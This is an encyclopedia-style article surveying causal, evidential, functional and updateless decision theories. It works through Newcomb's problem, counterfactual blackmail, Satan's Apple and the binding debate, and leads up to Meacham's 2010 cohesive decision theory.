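# Updateless causal decision theory and cohesive decision theory

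## Two questions every decision theory answers

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and values. Most of the modern literature divides between two rules. In causal decision theory (CDT), the agent evaluates an option by what it would cause, holding fixed everything the option does not affect. In evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent evaluates an option by how good it expects the world to be, given that it takes that option. Updateless causal decision theory is a family of rules under which the agent considers only causal effects, as in CDT, but ranks whole policies (plans for every situation it might meet) using the beliefs it held before it observed anything. The agent then does what the best policy prescribes for its current situation.

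Interest in such rules goes back to Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor has since left, and the agent knows all of this.

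| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An EDT agent calculates the expected payoff conditional on each choice. One-boxing gives 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000, and two-boxing gives 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes only the one box. A CDT agent reasons that the box is already full or already empty, so it uses the same probability p that the box is full for both choices. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the CDT agent takes both boxes.

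The two rules disagree even when the predictor is much less reliable than that. With these sums at stake, EDT favours one-boxing once the predictor's reliability passes 50.05%, as Barnett notes in an Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. Both agents do the arithmetic correctly, but they put different probabilities into the same formula.

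### Supposing that an act happens

An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. These probabilities have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who decides not to study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying raises his chance of passing.

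Everyone agrees about the student. The trouble starts when one asks what "the probability of an outcome if I do this" means, and Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the formula so as to leave that open:

EU(a) = Σ Cr(w : a) × U(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w. U(w) is the value the agent puts on w, and Cr(w : a) is its credence, or degree of belief, in w on the supposition that it performs act a. The colon is a placeholder for a way of supposing an act, and different ways yield different decision theories.

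Conditioning fills it for EDT. The probability of w conditional on a is the probability of both together divided by the probability of a. To see what this does, take an agent who begins evenly divided about what it will do in Newcomb's problem. Its credences over the four possible situations are these:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Agent two-boxes | 0.005 | 0.495 |

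Conditioning on one-boxing deletes the lower row and rescales the upper row to sum to one, which gives a probability of 0.99 that the box is full.

Imaging, which David Lewis introduced and James Joyce later used in CDT, moves probability between worlds rather than deleting any. Imaging on one-boxing moves the probability of each world in which the agent two-boxes to the nearest world in which the agent one-boxes. Causal facts determine which world is nearest, and since the choice has no influence on the box, the nearest world is one with the same contents. So 0.005 moves up the left-hand column, 0.495 moves up the right-hand column, and the box is full with probability 0.5, so one-boxing is worth $500,000. Imaging on two-boxing also leaves the box full with probability 0.5, so two-boxing is worth $501,000.

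Conditioning on an act can give the wrong answer about what would happen if the agent took it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who must pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that she picked up the $1, she probably had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had simply taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. Conditioning also gives no answer for an act the agent assigns probability zero, because the formula divides by zero.

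CDT has several other formulations. Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability of the conditional "if the agent did a, then s would happen". Lewis averaged over complete hypotheses about what does and does not depend causally on the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, these versions agree wherever a case meets their background assumptions, and Newcomb's problem does. The version that matters most for updateless rules comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes as arrows in a graph. For Newcomb's problem a small graph is enough:

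```
policy ---> prediction ---> opaque box ---> payoff
policy ---> act --------------------------> payoff
```

The variable on the left, the policy node, represents the feature of the agent that the predictor studied and that later produces the act. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "predisposition" and Barnett calls it "policy". Pearl's intervention do(act = one-box) cuts the arrow into the act, sets the act's value from outside, and recalculates whatever lies downstream. This includes the payoff but not the opaque box, so the probability that the box is full doesn't change, and two-boxing wins by $1,000 again. Someone who conditions on the act instead reasons backwards from the act to the policy and then forwards to the box, so the choice is evidence about whether the box contains the million.

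The graph also shows a third option, since Pearl's mathematics allows an intervention on the policy node instead of the act. The prediction, the contents of the box and the act are then all downstream of the intervention, and one-boxing wins on purely causal grounds. Whether an agent standing in front of the boxes may reason this way depends on whether its policy really is a cause of the prediction and whether it can still be said to choose that policy. The rules in the updateless causal family differ on this point.

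### Which dependence counts

Yudkowsky and Soares, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, propose a third kind of dependence besides evidential and causal, which they call "subjunctive dependence". For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048. Neither display causes the other, but they match because both calculators compute the same function. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink. Subjunctive dependence includes ordinary causation as well as logical connections like the one between the displays.

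Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. In the graph, a node for the procedure's output replaces the policy node, and the intervention is on that node. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent is like the second calculator. Setting the output to one-boxing makes the box full with probability 0.99, so the expected values are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as for EDT. The two theories can disagree when an act is only statistically associated with an unwelcome fact. An EDT agent treats the association as a reason against the act, but an FDT agent does not, because no copy or model of its procedure produced the fact. Barnett describes the three relations as nested, with every causal dependence also subjunctive and every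 subjunctive dependence also evidential.

This approach leaves FDT with an unsolved problem. A procedure that outputs "one-box" on a given input does so as a matter of logic, so asking what would follow if it output "two-box" means reasoning from a contradiction. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, and Barnett argues that FDT as stated could therefore endorse any act. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, pointing out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out false. But they grant that nobody has a satisfactory method for working out which things depend logically on which, whereas Pearl and others have developed methods for inferring causal graphs from data. For now, whoever draws an FDT graph has to decide by judgement where the logical arrows go. This is a large part of why a theory that might handle predictors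 with causal arrows alone is appealing.

### Acts judged now, policies judged beforehand

CDT and EDT, as presented so far, both assess a single act by what the agent currently believes. This assumption is independent of the choice between causes and evidence. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, isolate it with a case they call counterfactual blackmail. A researcher who can reliably predict an automated trader's behavior from its source code has written a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Only a $100 million payment from the trader would stop it. The researcher releases the virus only when confident that the trader will pay.

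Once the virus is out, a CDT agent compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million or more, and pays. The researcher releases the virus because they foresee this. Judged from before the researcher has looked at the code, a policy of paying leads to the demand and a loss of $100 million, while a policy of refusing loses nothing because the researcher never makes the demand.

A policy in this sense is a function from observations to acts. With two possible observations and two possible acts there are four policies. A rule that judges policies by the prior, the agent's probabilities before the observations in question, uses Meacham's formula with two substitutions:

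EU(π) = Σ Cr₀(w : π) × U(w)

Here π is a policy and Cr₀ is the prior. The agent finds the policy π* with the highest value and, on observing x, performs π*(x). This kind of rule is updateless because the agent never revises the probabilities it uses to rank its options.

Despite the name, an updateless agent can respond to what it sees, because a policy may prescribe different acts for different observations. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) includes an example with an urn of five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and an agent is scored on how accurately it states the probability that each one is red. The policy with the best prior expectation is to report the share of red balls among those left in the urn, and an agent that updated after every draw would report the same. The two approaches recommend different acts only when what the agent would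 do on one observation affects outcomes in other situations, typically because somebody has predicted it.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that agents who select policies outperform agents who condition on what they observe, which is right if performance is measured by the prior. This will not satisfy someone who judges the choice from the agent's position after the observation. An agent that refuses when the virus is already running loses at least $50 million more than it had to, and knows it. Each side is correct given the beliefs it uses, and they disagree about whether the prior or the updated beliefs should govern the act.

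The comparison of policies favours refusal only on the unstated premise that the prediction varies with the policy. For a theory that counts evidence or logical connections, a reliable predictor more or less guarantees this. A theory that counts only causes needs the policy to be a cause of the prediction, and assessing the policy from the prior does not make it one.

### Combining the answers

The formula for policies shows why the two questions are independent. The interpretation of the colon determines which kind of dependence counts. The other question is whether to assess acts using current credences or policies using prior ones. Any interpretation of the colon can be combined with either option.

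| Dependence that counts | Act, judged by current beliefs | Policy, judged by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | EDT | Updateless EDT |
| Causal | CDT | Updateless CDT |
| Logical | Timeless decision theory | FDT; Wei Dai's updateless decision theory |

Updateless CDT is in the middle cell of the right-hand column. Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010) has a causal version, which belongs in the same cell, and an evidential version, which belongs in the cell above. Soares and Fallenstein briefly mention "an updateless variant of CDT" and treat it as a partial solution. They argue that it resists counterfactual blackmail, but not a blackmailer who works from a copy of the agent's code made before the agent had any chance to choose.

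In the bottom row, timeless decision theory is Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, which used logical dependence but still judged acts by updated beliefs. FDT is in the right-hand column, although the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares print ranks acts. When an FDT agent observes x, it intervenes on the node for what its procedure outputs given x, rather than conditioning its model of the world on x as a CDT agent would. Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that their preferred version ranks policies directly.

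Wei Dai published his theory on LessWrong, a forum devoted to rationality and AI, and others later named it "updateless decision theory". He asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code and an input containing all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm considers each output it might return for that input, works out what would follow in every program it cares about that runs the algorithm or something logically equivalent to it, and returns the output with the best expected result. The world itself counts as one such program. Dai left the probabilities of these logical consequences to an unspecified "mathematical intuition". LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on the theory places it closer to EDT than to CDT because it conditions on the agent's choice rather than intervening on it. The theory's cell in the table therefore matches what Dai wanted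 to capture but fits his method somewhat less well.

Dai's first version also shows that the right-hand column combines two separate features, judging by the prior and choosing whole policies. That version judged by the prior but chose an output for one input at a time, which can fail in a case described in the LessWrong entry. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that expects its counterpart to choose $10 does best to choose $10 too, so it can get stuck with the smaller amount. Dai fixed this by ranking whole policies, which puts always choosing $20 first because it yields $20, while always choosing $10 yields $10 and the two mixed policies yield nothing. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets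 out the revised rule as an algorithm and observes that the agent needs to rank the policies only once if it remembers the best one. An agent can also judge whole policies by its current beliefs, and Barnett defends a causal version of this approach.

### The standard cases

Arguments about these theories return constantly to half a dozen problems besides Newcomb's.

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see inside both boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent sees that both boxes are full and must choose whether to take both or leave the $1,000.

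Counterfactual mugging involves a fair coin and a trustworthy, reliable predictor. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $5. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $5 on tails. The agent knows the coin has landed tails. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in March 2009. Dai's version, from a few months later, has stakes of $100 and $10,000.

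In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and its psychological twin are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each chooses to cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason in the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Although there is no predictor, Lewis argued in 1979 that this is the same problem as Newcomb's, since a replica of the agent is one way of predicting what the agent will do.

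The smoking lesion is a hypothetical case in which a lesion makes people fond of smoking and also causes a fatal cancer. The cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it, and smoking itself does no harm. The agent cannot tell whether it has the lesion, and it values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000.

XOR blackmail, named after the logical operation "exclusive or", is based on a case in Soares and Fallenstein's paper. An agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cause $1,000,000 in damage. The agent then receives a letter from an honest and infallible predictor who knows whether the rumour is true. In it, the predictor asks for $1,000 and explains that it sends the letter only if exactly one of two things holds: there are no termites and the agent will pay on receiving it, or there are termites and the agent will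 not.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. Death would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. A driver offers a lift to the city in return for a promise to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. The agent has now reached the city and is standing near a cash machine, deciding whether to pay.

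## The dispute over binding oneself, 1986 to 2010

The agent in Parfit's hitchhiker, now safe in the city, would do better by keeping the $1,000, but a driver who foresaw that it would keep the money would have left it in the desert. This is a dynamic choice problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* defines such a problem as one where each choice in a series seems well suited to the agent's concerns but the series as a whole serves them badly. An agent could escape many of these problems if it could bind itself, meaning commit irrevocably to a future course of action. Philosophers disagreed about agents that cannot bind themselves. Some held that a rational agent carries out a good plan anyway, others that an agent that cannot bind itself is rational and simply in a bad situation. Meacham's 2010 paper, the source of cohesive decision theory, contributed to this dispute.

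### Sticking to a plan

According to MacIntosh's outline in *Two Gauthiers?*, David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) holds that it is rational to become disposed to cooperate with people who are similarly disposed, because this disposition brings the highest utility one can practically attain. It also holds that once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it, even when defecting would bring more utility.

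Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, attacked Gauthier's step from the claim that a disposition is rational to have to the claim that it is rational to act on. He used a story about two people on a desert island. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, a change the bomber can detect. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both unless he is given a coconut. Gauthier's argument implies that it is rational to keep the coconut and die. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted this but later revised his view.

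Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gave a more cautious account, using the example of two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's in a fortnight, and both gain if they harvest together. The neighbour will help only if he expects help in return. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning the help once he has received it. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so a false assurance would fail, and the farmer cannot sincerely promise to help while believing that he will have sufficient reason not to. Each therefore harvests alone, and both are worse off.

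Gauthier blames the farmer's way of deliberating. He holds that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible. People who honour their assurances can give sincere ones, and so they get the help. But Gauthier thinks an agent should carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never made one.

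Gauthier applies the account to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich donor will pay an agent $1,000,000 if, at midnight, the agent sincerely intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin causes a day of misery but no lasting harm. By morning, drinking can't affect whether the agent gets the money. Gauthier's agent drinks anyway, because being rich and ill for a day is better than never having formed the intention. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka’s Toxin Puzzle*, examines two arguments, including Gauthier's, that drinking is rational because the intention was, and concludes that both fail.

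The limit on commitments separates Gauthier from the updateless theories. In another of his examples, the farmer gets 5 units of value if he harvests alone. Exchanging help is worth 8 to him with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, an average of 6.4, but the neighbour will help only if given an unconditional assurance. If the farmer learns after the neighbour has helped that he has been unlucky, honouring the assurance would leave him with nothing. He would have had 5 if he had never given it, so under Gauthier's limit he may break it. Under a rule that ranks policies by the prior, he must honour it, because 6.4 exceeds 5 and the bad news does not change the ranking. Counterfactual mugging has the same structure, since the agent pays after tails for the sake of what it would have received on heads.

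Gauthier partly makes up for this by allowing general policies of giving assurances or making threats. For instance, a firm may retaliate at a loss against a competitor's price cut if it is still better off than it would have expected to be without a policy of retaliating.

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defends the "resolute chooser", who forms the intention to drink the toxin and then drinks it, because a general policy of following through leaves him better off. McClennen compares the agent's present and future selves to two people who need to coordinate. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* reads him as requiring that the plan be defensible both when the agent makes it and when the agent acts on it, so the later self has its own reason to comply.

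In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman asks for a prior intention and sensible habits about when to reconsider it. People form intentions in advance because deliberation takes time and because they need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. Someone who has chosen the theatre over a concert may find that the tickets cost more than expected. They might favour the concert if they reconsidered, but the gain could easily be too small to justify the effort of rethinking. If a habit of leaving such decisions alone serves the agent well in the long run, the habit is rational and the resulting act is reasonable.

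Bratman does not go so far as to endorse drinking the toxin, however. He holds that a reflective agent must reconsider a plan when abandoning it would obviously be better, even allowing for the drawbacks of reconsidering. Sticking to the plan because the habit of doing so is generally useful would be a kind of rule-worship, which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart had accused utilitarians of when they follow useful rules even though breaking them would do more good. Bratman conjectures that the case may be different for someone designing an artificial planner, who can build in whichever habits work best overall without having to justify each resulting act to the planner.

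### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) took the opposite side in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, published in *Mind* in 2004. The paper describes a case in which agents who choose well at every step end up with a terrible outcome, although nobody is predicting their choices or reading their intentions. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes within minutes. Eve can accept any finite number of pieces without penalty, but if she accepts infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden.

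The original version only ranks Eve's priorities, with the Garden first and the apple second. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2, the second is worth 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on, while expulsion is worth −10. Eve believes her decision about any one piece has no bearing on her other decisions.

Taking the first piece gains Eve 1/2 whatever she does later. If she is going to accept infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled whether or not she takes this one. If she is going to accept only finitely many, she will stay in the Garden either way. So she takes it, and by the same reasoning she takes every later piece. The pieces are worth 1 in total and expulsion subtracts 10, so she ends up with −9. She knew this before the first offer, and she also knew that she would have 0 if she refused every piece and 7/8 if she accepted only the first three.

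Satan's Apple depends on there being infinitely many pieces, because then no single refusal makes the difference. If there were a thousand pieces and the penalty were for taking all of them, Eve could take 999 and save herself by refusing the last.

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is rationally required to take every piece, provided she cannot bind herself and is sure that no choice influences her later ones. But if taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should refuse it. If she can bind herself, she should commit to a large finite number of pieces. Any large number will do, and none is best because one more piece is always better. An ordinary plan to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because she can drop it when the next piece arrives and gains by doing so. Binding also has to be extremely reliable.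 If each later piece carried an independent one-in-ten-million chance that she would slip and accept it, she would end up accepting infinitely many with probability 1.

To make the conclusion easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he serves Eve best by recommending piece 37. The same is true of every other adviser, so Eve loses the Garden even though nobody has made a mistake. If an adviser thinks the others resemble him, advising against his piece would be evidence that they do the same, but Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists and give this no weight. They also reject the idea that a sequence of choices could be irrational when each choice in it is rational, because people only ever face particular decisions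 at particular times. They think Eve is rational and loses the Garden because she cannot bind herself.

Eve's repeated reasoning leaves her open to a series of trades that is certain to lose her money, although her preferences have no obvious fault. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) conclude in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* that if neither binding nor any other proposed solution works, such a sure loss does not prove that an agent is irrational.

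### The Binding Principle

Meacham turned the defence of Eve into a general claim, which the defence's authors confirmed in correspondence. Under his Binding Principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He restricted the principle to rules whose advice is determined by the agent's current credences, utilities and available acts. This excludes trick rules, such as one that requires agents to maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimise it if they cannot.

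Being able to bind oneself might mean having more willpower or having more options, and Meacham shows that only more options would help Eve. With perfect willpower she would carry out whatever she planned, but if she follows CDT at every step, she plans to take every piece. She could carry out a different plan only by no longer following CDT.

He defines the extra options using a decision tree, which has a node for each decision the agent might face and a branch for each act available there. He then adds a "binding act" to every node for each policy, which takes the agent straight to the outcome it would have reached by following that policy from that node onwards. The enlarged tree is called a binding tree, and an agent can bind itself if it is in one.

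### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The principle would weaken an old argument for EDT. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem usually end up far richer than two-boxers, which suggests that one-boxing is rational. Causal decision theorists usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. Meacham finds this answer consistent but unlikely to persuade anyone, since an EDT agent will reply that an act which predictably earns a million is the rational one. Causalists have a better answer if they can show that the same argument also counts against EDT.

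Allan Gibbard and William Harper presented the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An EDT agent who can see the contents takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. The predictor foresees this, so both agents usually find only the $1,000.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, offered a case in which EDT does worse than CDT. The Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. An agent must bet on every game at these stakes:

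| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win. A CDT agent ignores this, because the announcement has no bearing on which team will win. It always bets on the Yankees and can expect to win nine bets and lose one, finishing $7 up. An EDT agent prefers the Red Sox whichever announcement it hears, because a winning bet on them pays $2 rather than $1 and a losing bet costs $1 rather than $2. It therefore always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to win one bet and lose nine, finishing $7 down.

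Before the announcement, the EDT agent prefers to bet on the Yankees, but it knows that it will change its mind whatever it hears. Arntzenius traces such reversals to the probabilities that EDT uses. An agent's present credence in a proposition should equal the credence it expects, on average, to have after receiving evidence. Credences conditional on an act need not average out this way, so EDT's ranking of acts can shift in a direction the agent foresees. CDT weights each possible causal situation by its unconditional probability, which does average out.

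Evidentialists have contested the example. Ahmed and Price's *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’* (2012) argues, among other things, that it is subtly incoherent. Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* (2021) discusses another reply, from a later book by Arif Ahmed, that what counts is the return an agent can foresee from its evidence when it chooses. An agent that already knows it will win can foresee a higher return from betting on the Red Sox. Schwarz objects that this judges decision rules by EDT's own standard. He thinks every version of the "why ain'cha rich" argument begs the question, because each side uses its own theory to decide which agents faced "the same choice". For a causalist, someone choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 did not face the same choice as someone choosing between nothing and $1,000. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* develops a causal theory on which the sign of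 rationality is how much wealth an agent creates in the long run, not how much it has.

Under the Binding Principle, neither counterexample to EDT succeeds. An EDT agent that can bind itself commits to taking one box before it sees the contents, so the predictor fills the box. It also commits to betting on the Yankees before the first announcement, and finishes $7 ahead, as the CDT agent does.

CDT cannot be rescued in this way, because a commitment helps a causal agent only if it comes early enough to affect the prediction. Meacham imagines a predictor that made its forecast before the agent was born. However early she binds herself, she cannot affect that forecast, so by causal reckoning binding herself to one box would only cost her $1,000. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000, while an EDT agent takes one and gets the million. If the forecast had come after her first chance to bind herself,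 she would have committed to one box on causal grounds. Likewise, Gauthier's toxin drinker earns the million because the intention exists before the donor checks for it.

The same argument may seem to work against EDT if an agent is born knowing what the boxes contain. Even if she could bind herself, an EDT agent would then take both boxes and end up poor. Meacham replies that the argument applies only to agents who expect, ahead of time, that one act will leave them richer and then perform the other. An agent born knowing the contents never expects one-boxing to leave her richer. This is a fair reply, but a CDT agent would say that she never expected one-boxing to *make* her richer either. She expected one-boxers to be richer, and she considers that kind of expectation irrelevant to her choice.

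### Rules that recommend themselves

The philosopher Brian Skyrms had asked in 1982 whether a decision rule would recommend adopting itself. Meacham calls a rule self-recommending, for an agent with given credences and utilities, if the policies its followers carry out are among those the rule ranks highest. He sets aside agents who expect to forget things, change their values or break the rule. For example, an agent that knows a coin landed heads but will soon forget it may rank "always bet on heads" above following EDT, but this is not a criticism of EDT.

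Both standard theories still fail the test. With transparent boxes, EDT ranks a policy of always taking one box above the policy that EDT agents actually follow. In Satan's Apple, CDT ranks taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping far above what Eve does by following CDT at each step. Satan's Apple has no predictor, so this failure doesn't depend on any dispute about causes and evidence.

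If agents can bind themselves, both theories give the right result in these cases, because the agent can choose the better policy directly. Under the Binding Principle, the theories' failures when agents cannot bind themselves would therefore not count against them. The same would be true of some of CDT's trouble with unstable decisions, where settling on one act makes another look better.

### Meacham's case against the principle

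Meacham thinks this excuse fails because an agent that can bind itself has more acts available, and so faces a different decision problem. Even if Eve would have been fine had she been able to bind herself, her theory still leads her to disaster in the situation she is actually in.

Meacham supports this with a parallel from Death in Damascus, where Death waits in whichever of two cities she has predicted a man will choose. Defenders of CDT have appealed to "mixed acts", such as letting a coin decide, which would let the man survive half the time if Death could not predict the coin. Meacham suggests that hardly anyone should conclude from this that CDT's results for people without such a coin don't matter. Access to mixed acts is desirable, but so is omniscience, and nobody excuses a theory for giving bad advice to people who lack it.

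Meacham does not discuss one difference between the two cases. An unpredictable coin gives the man a chance of survival that he did not have before. Binding gives Eve no new chance, because by definition each binding act leads to an outcome that some policy would have produced anyway. She could always have stayed in the Garden by refusing enough pieces. This difference weakens the parallel but strengthens the case against the principle. If Eve could have reached the good outcome anyway, her inability to bind herself cannot fully explain why she missed it, and her decision rule must be part of the explanation.

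Arntzenius and colleagues could give up the principle and keep their argument about the advisers. If only single choices can be rational or irrational, and Eve gains by taking each piece, then she has done nothing irrational. Meacham shows that mentioning her inability to bind herself adds nothing to this defence. He counts the disaster as one demerit among many considerations, does not claim to have refuted CDT, and grants that some standard theory may still be the best available. Rejecting the principle also lets causalists cite the transparent boxes and the baseball bets again, so comparisons of wealth no longer favour EDT over CDT.

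Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result does not count against any particular rule if no rule could avoid it without binding. This principle protects CDT only if no rule can avoid the result without binding, and he names Gauthier, McClennen and Bratman as having proposed rules that do.

Gauthier's account keeps Eve in the Garden, since stopping as planned after a million pieces leaves her far better off than having made no plan. It is less clear whether Bratman's does. The next piece is worth so little that an Eve with limited time and attention would be right not to reconsider. But if deliberating takes her no time or effort, she can see that the piece is a pure gain, and Bratman tells agents to reconsider in such obvious cases. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a condition he added later, that at the end the agent must be glad if it kept to its plan and sorry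 if it did not. An Eve who abandoned her plan and lost Eden would certainly be sorry, but someone who collected the million dollars in the toxin puzzle and then skipped the toxin would not.

All three accounts rely on a disposition, resolution or earlier plan that the agent brings to the decision, so they don't help Eve if she has none. Meacham constructs cohesive decision theory to show that a rule can work without these. It tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do if they had been able to.

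## Cohesive decision theory as Meacham stated it in 2010

Meacham spends less than a page of his main text on the rule and puts most of his discussion in a long footnote. He needed the rule only as a counterexample to the claim that every rule leads agents like Eve to disaster unless they can bind themselves. But in the footnote he calls the theory interesting in its own right and considers what it demands of agents, where it is ambiguous, and how it might extend to several agents.

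### How the rule works

In Meacham's terms, a decision problem consists of an agent's current credences, its current utilities and the acts available to it. A comprehensive strategy is a function that assigns to every decision problem one of its available acts. It is a policy whose input is the whole decision problem, whereas the policies described so far take observations as input. Two observations that leave the agent with the same credences, utilities and available acts must therefore lead to the same act. Because a comprehensive strategy covers every problem the agent could ever face, the agent must, as Barnett points out, describe outcomes in enough detail to include what happens in all of those problems.

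The agent scores each strategy by its "cohesive expected utility":

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

CS is the proposition that the agent will act in accordance with the strategy. The function ic gives the agent's initial credences, iu its initial utilities, and the sum runs over possible worlds. The agent finds the strategy with the highest score and performs the act which that strategy assigns to the decision problem the agent now faces.

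The colon again leaves open how to suppose CS. Conditioning ic on CS gives the evidential version of the theory, and imaging gives the causal version. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its forecast before the agent was born, the two versions disagree about strategies just as EDT and CDT disagree about acts.

Even when the agent cannot affect the prediction, ranking whole strategies instead of single acts can change what a causal theory recommends. Meacham discusses a longer version of Death in Damascus, which he credits to Reed Richter. The man is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, and he chooses a direction afresh at every step. Night falls in five hours. If he is not in a city by then, jackals will eat him, which is worse than meeting Death. If he follows CDT, a few steps towards Aleppo make him more confident that Death is waiting there, so he turns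 round, and a few steps towards Damascus make him turn back again. He wanders for four hours, getting thirsty, and then walks to the nearer city. A cohesive agent compares whole walks. For every walk that wanders first and ends in Aleppo, another goes straight there and saves four hours in the desert. The same holds for Damascus, so no wandering strategy can have the highest score.

This solves less of the problem than it seems to, because the rule requires only that each act belong to some best strategy. Suppose "always step towards Aleppo" and "always step towards Damascus" tie for the best score. Each prescribes a step from wherever the man is standing, so he can follow one for a hundred paces and the other for the next hundred without breaking the rule. Meacham acknowledges a similar weakness in Satan's Apple, where the rule permits Eve to stop but doesn't require her to. He says that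 the theories of Gauthier, McClennen and Bratman do require it if she has planned or committed herself to stopping. A fixed order for choosing among equally good strategies would remove this weakness, but Meacham's theory doesn't include one.

### What the rule asks of an agent

The formula has no term for plans, promises or resolve, so an agent that has never thought about its situation before can work out which strategy it would have chosen at the outset and follow it now. Meacham concludes that the theory requires no more of agents than standard decision theory does. That is nearly right, but the formula requires agents to know their initial credences and utilities, and standard theory does not.

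As under other updateless rules, what the agent has learned still affects what it does, here because its current credences are part of the decision problem. Suppose someone's initial credence in rain is 0.3. By her initial credences, the best strategy is something like "carry an umbrella when rain seems likely". This morning she sees black clouds and her credence in rain rises to 0.9. Her decision problem is now one in which rain seems likely, so she takes the umbrella. Her initial credences select the strategy, and her current credences determine which part of it applies. Several people complained to Meacham that current credences should also select the strategy.

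### Whose credences are "initial"?

The theory's advice depends heavily on what ic is, and Meacham considers three possibilities. On the literal reading, ic is the first credence function the agent ever had. He finds this arbitrary, since it is unclear why an agent's first credences should have an authority that its latest ones lack. This reading also makes the advice depend on what the agent happened to believe at birth. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, who was born knowing what is in a pair of transparent boxes, began life certain that the million was missing. By her first credences, a strategy of taking one box is worth nothing and a strategy of taking both is worth $1,000, so on the evidential version she should take both.

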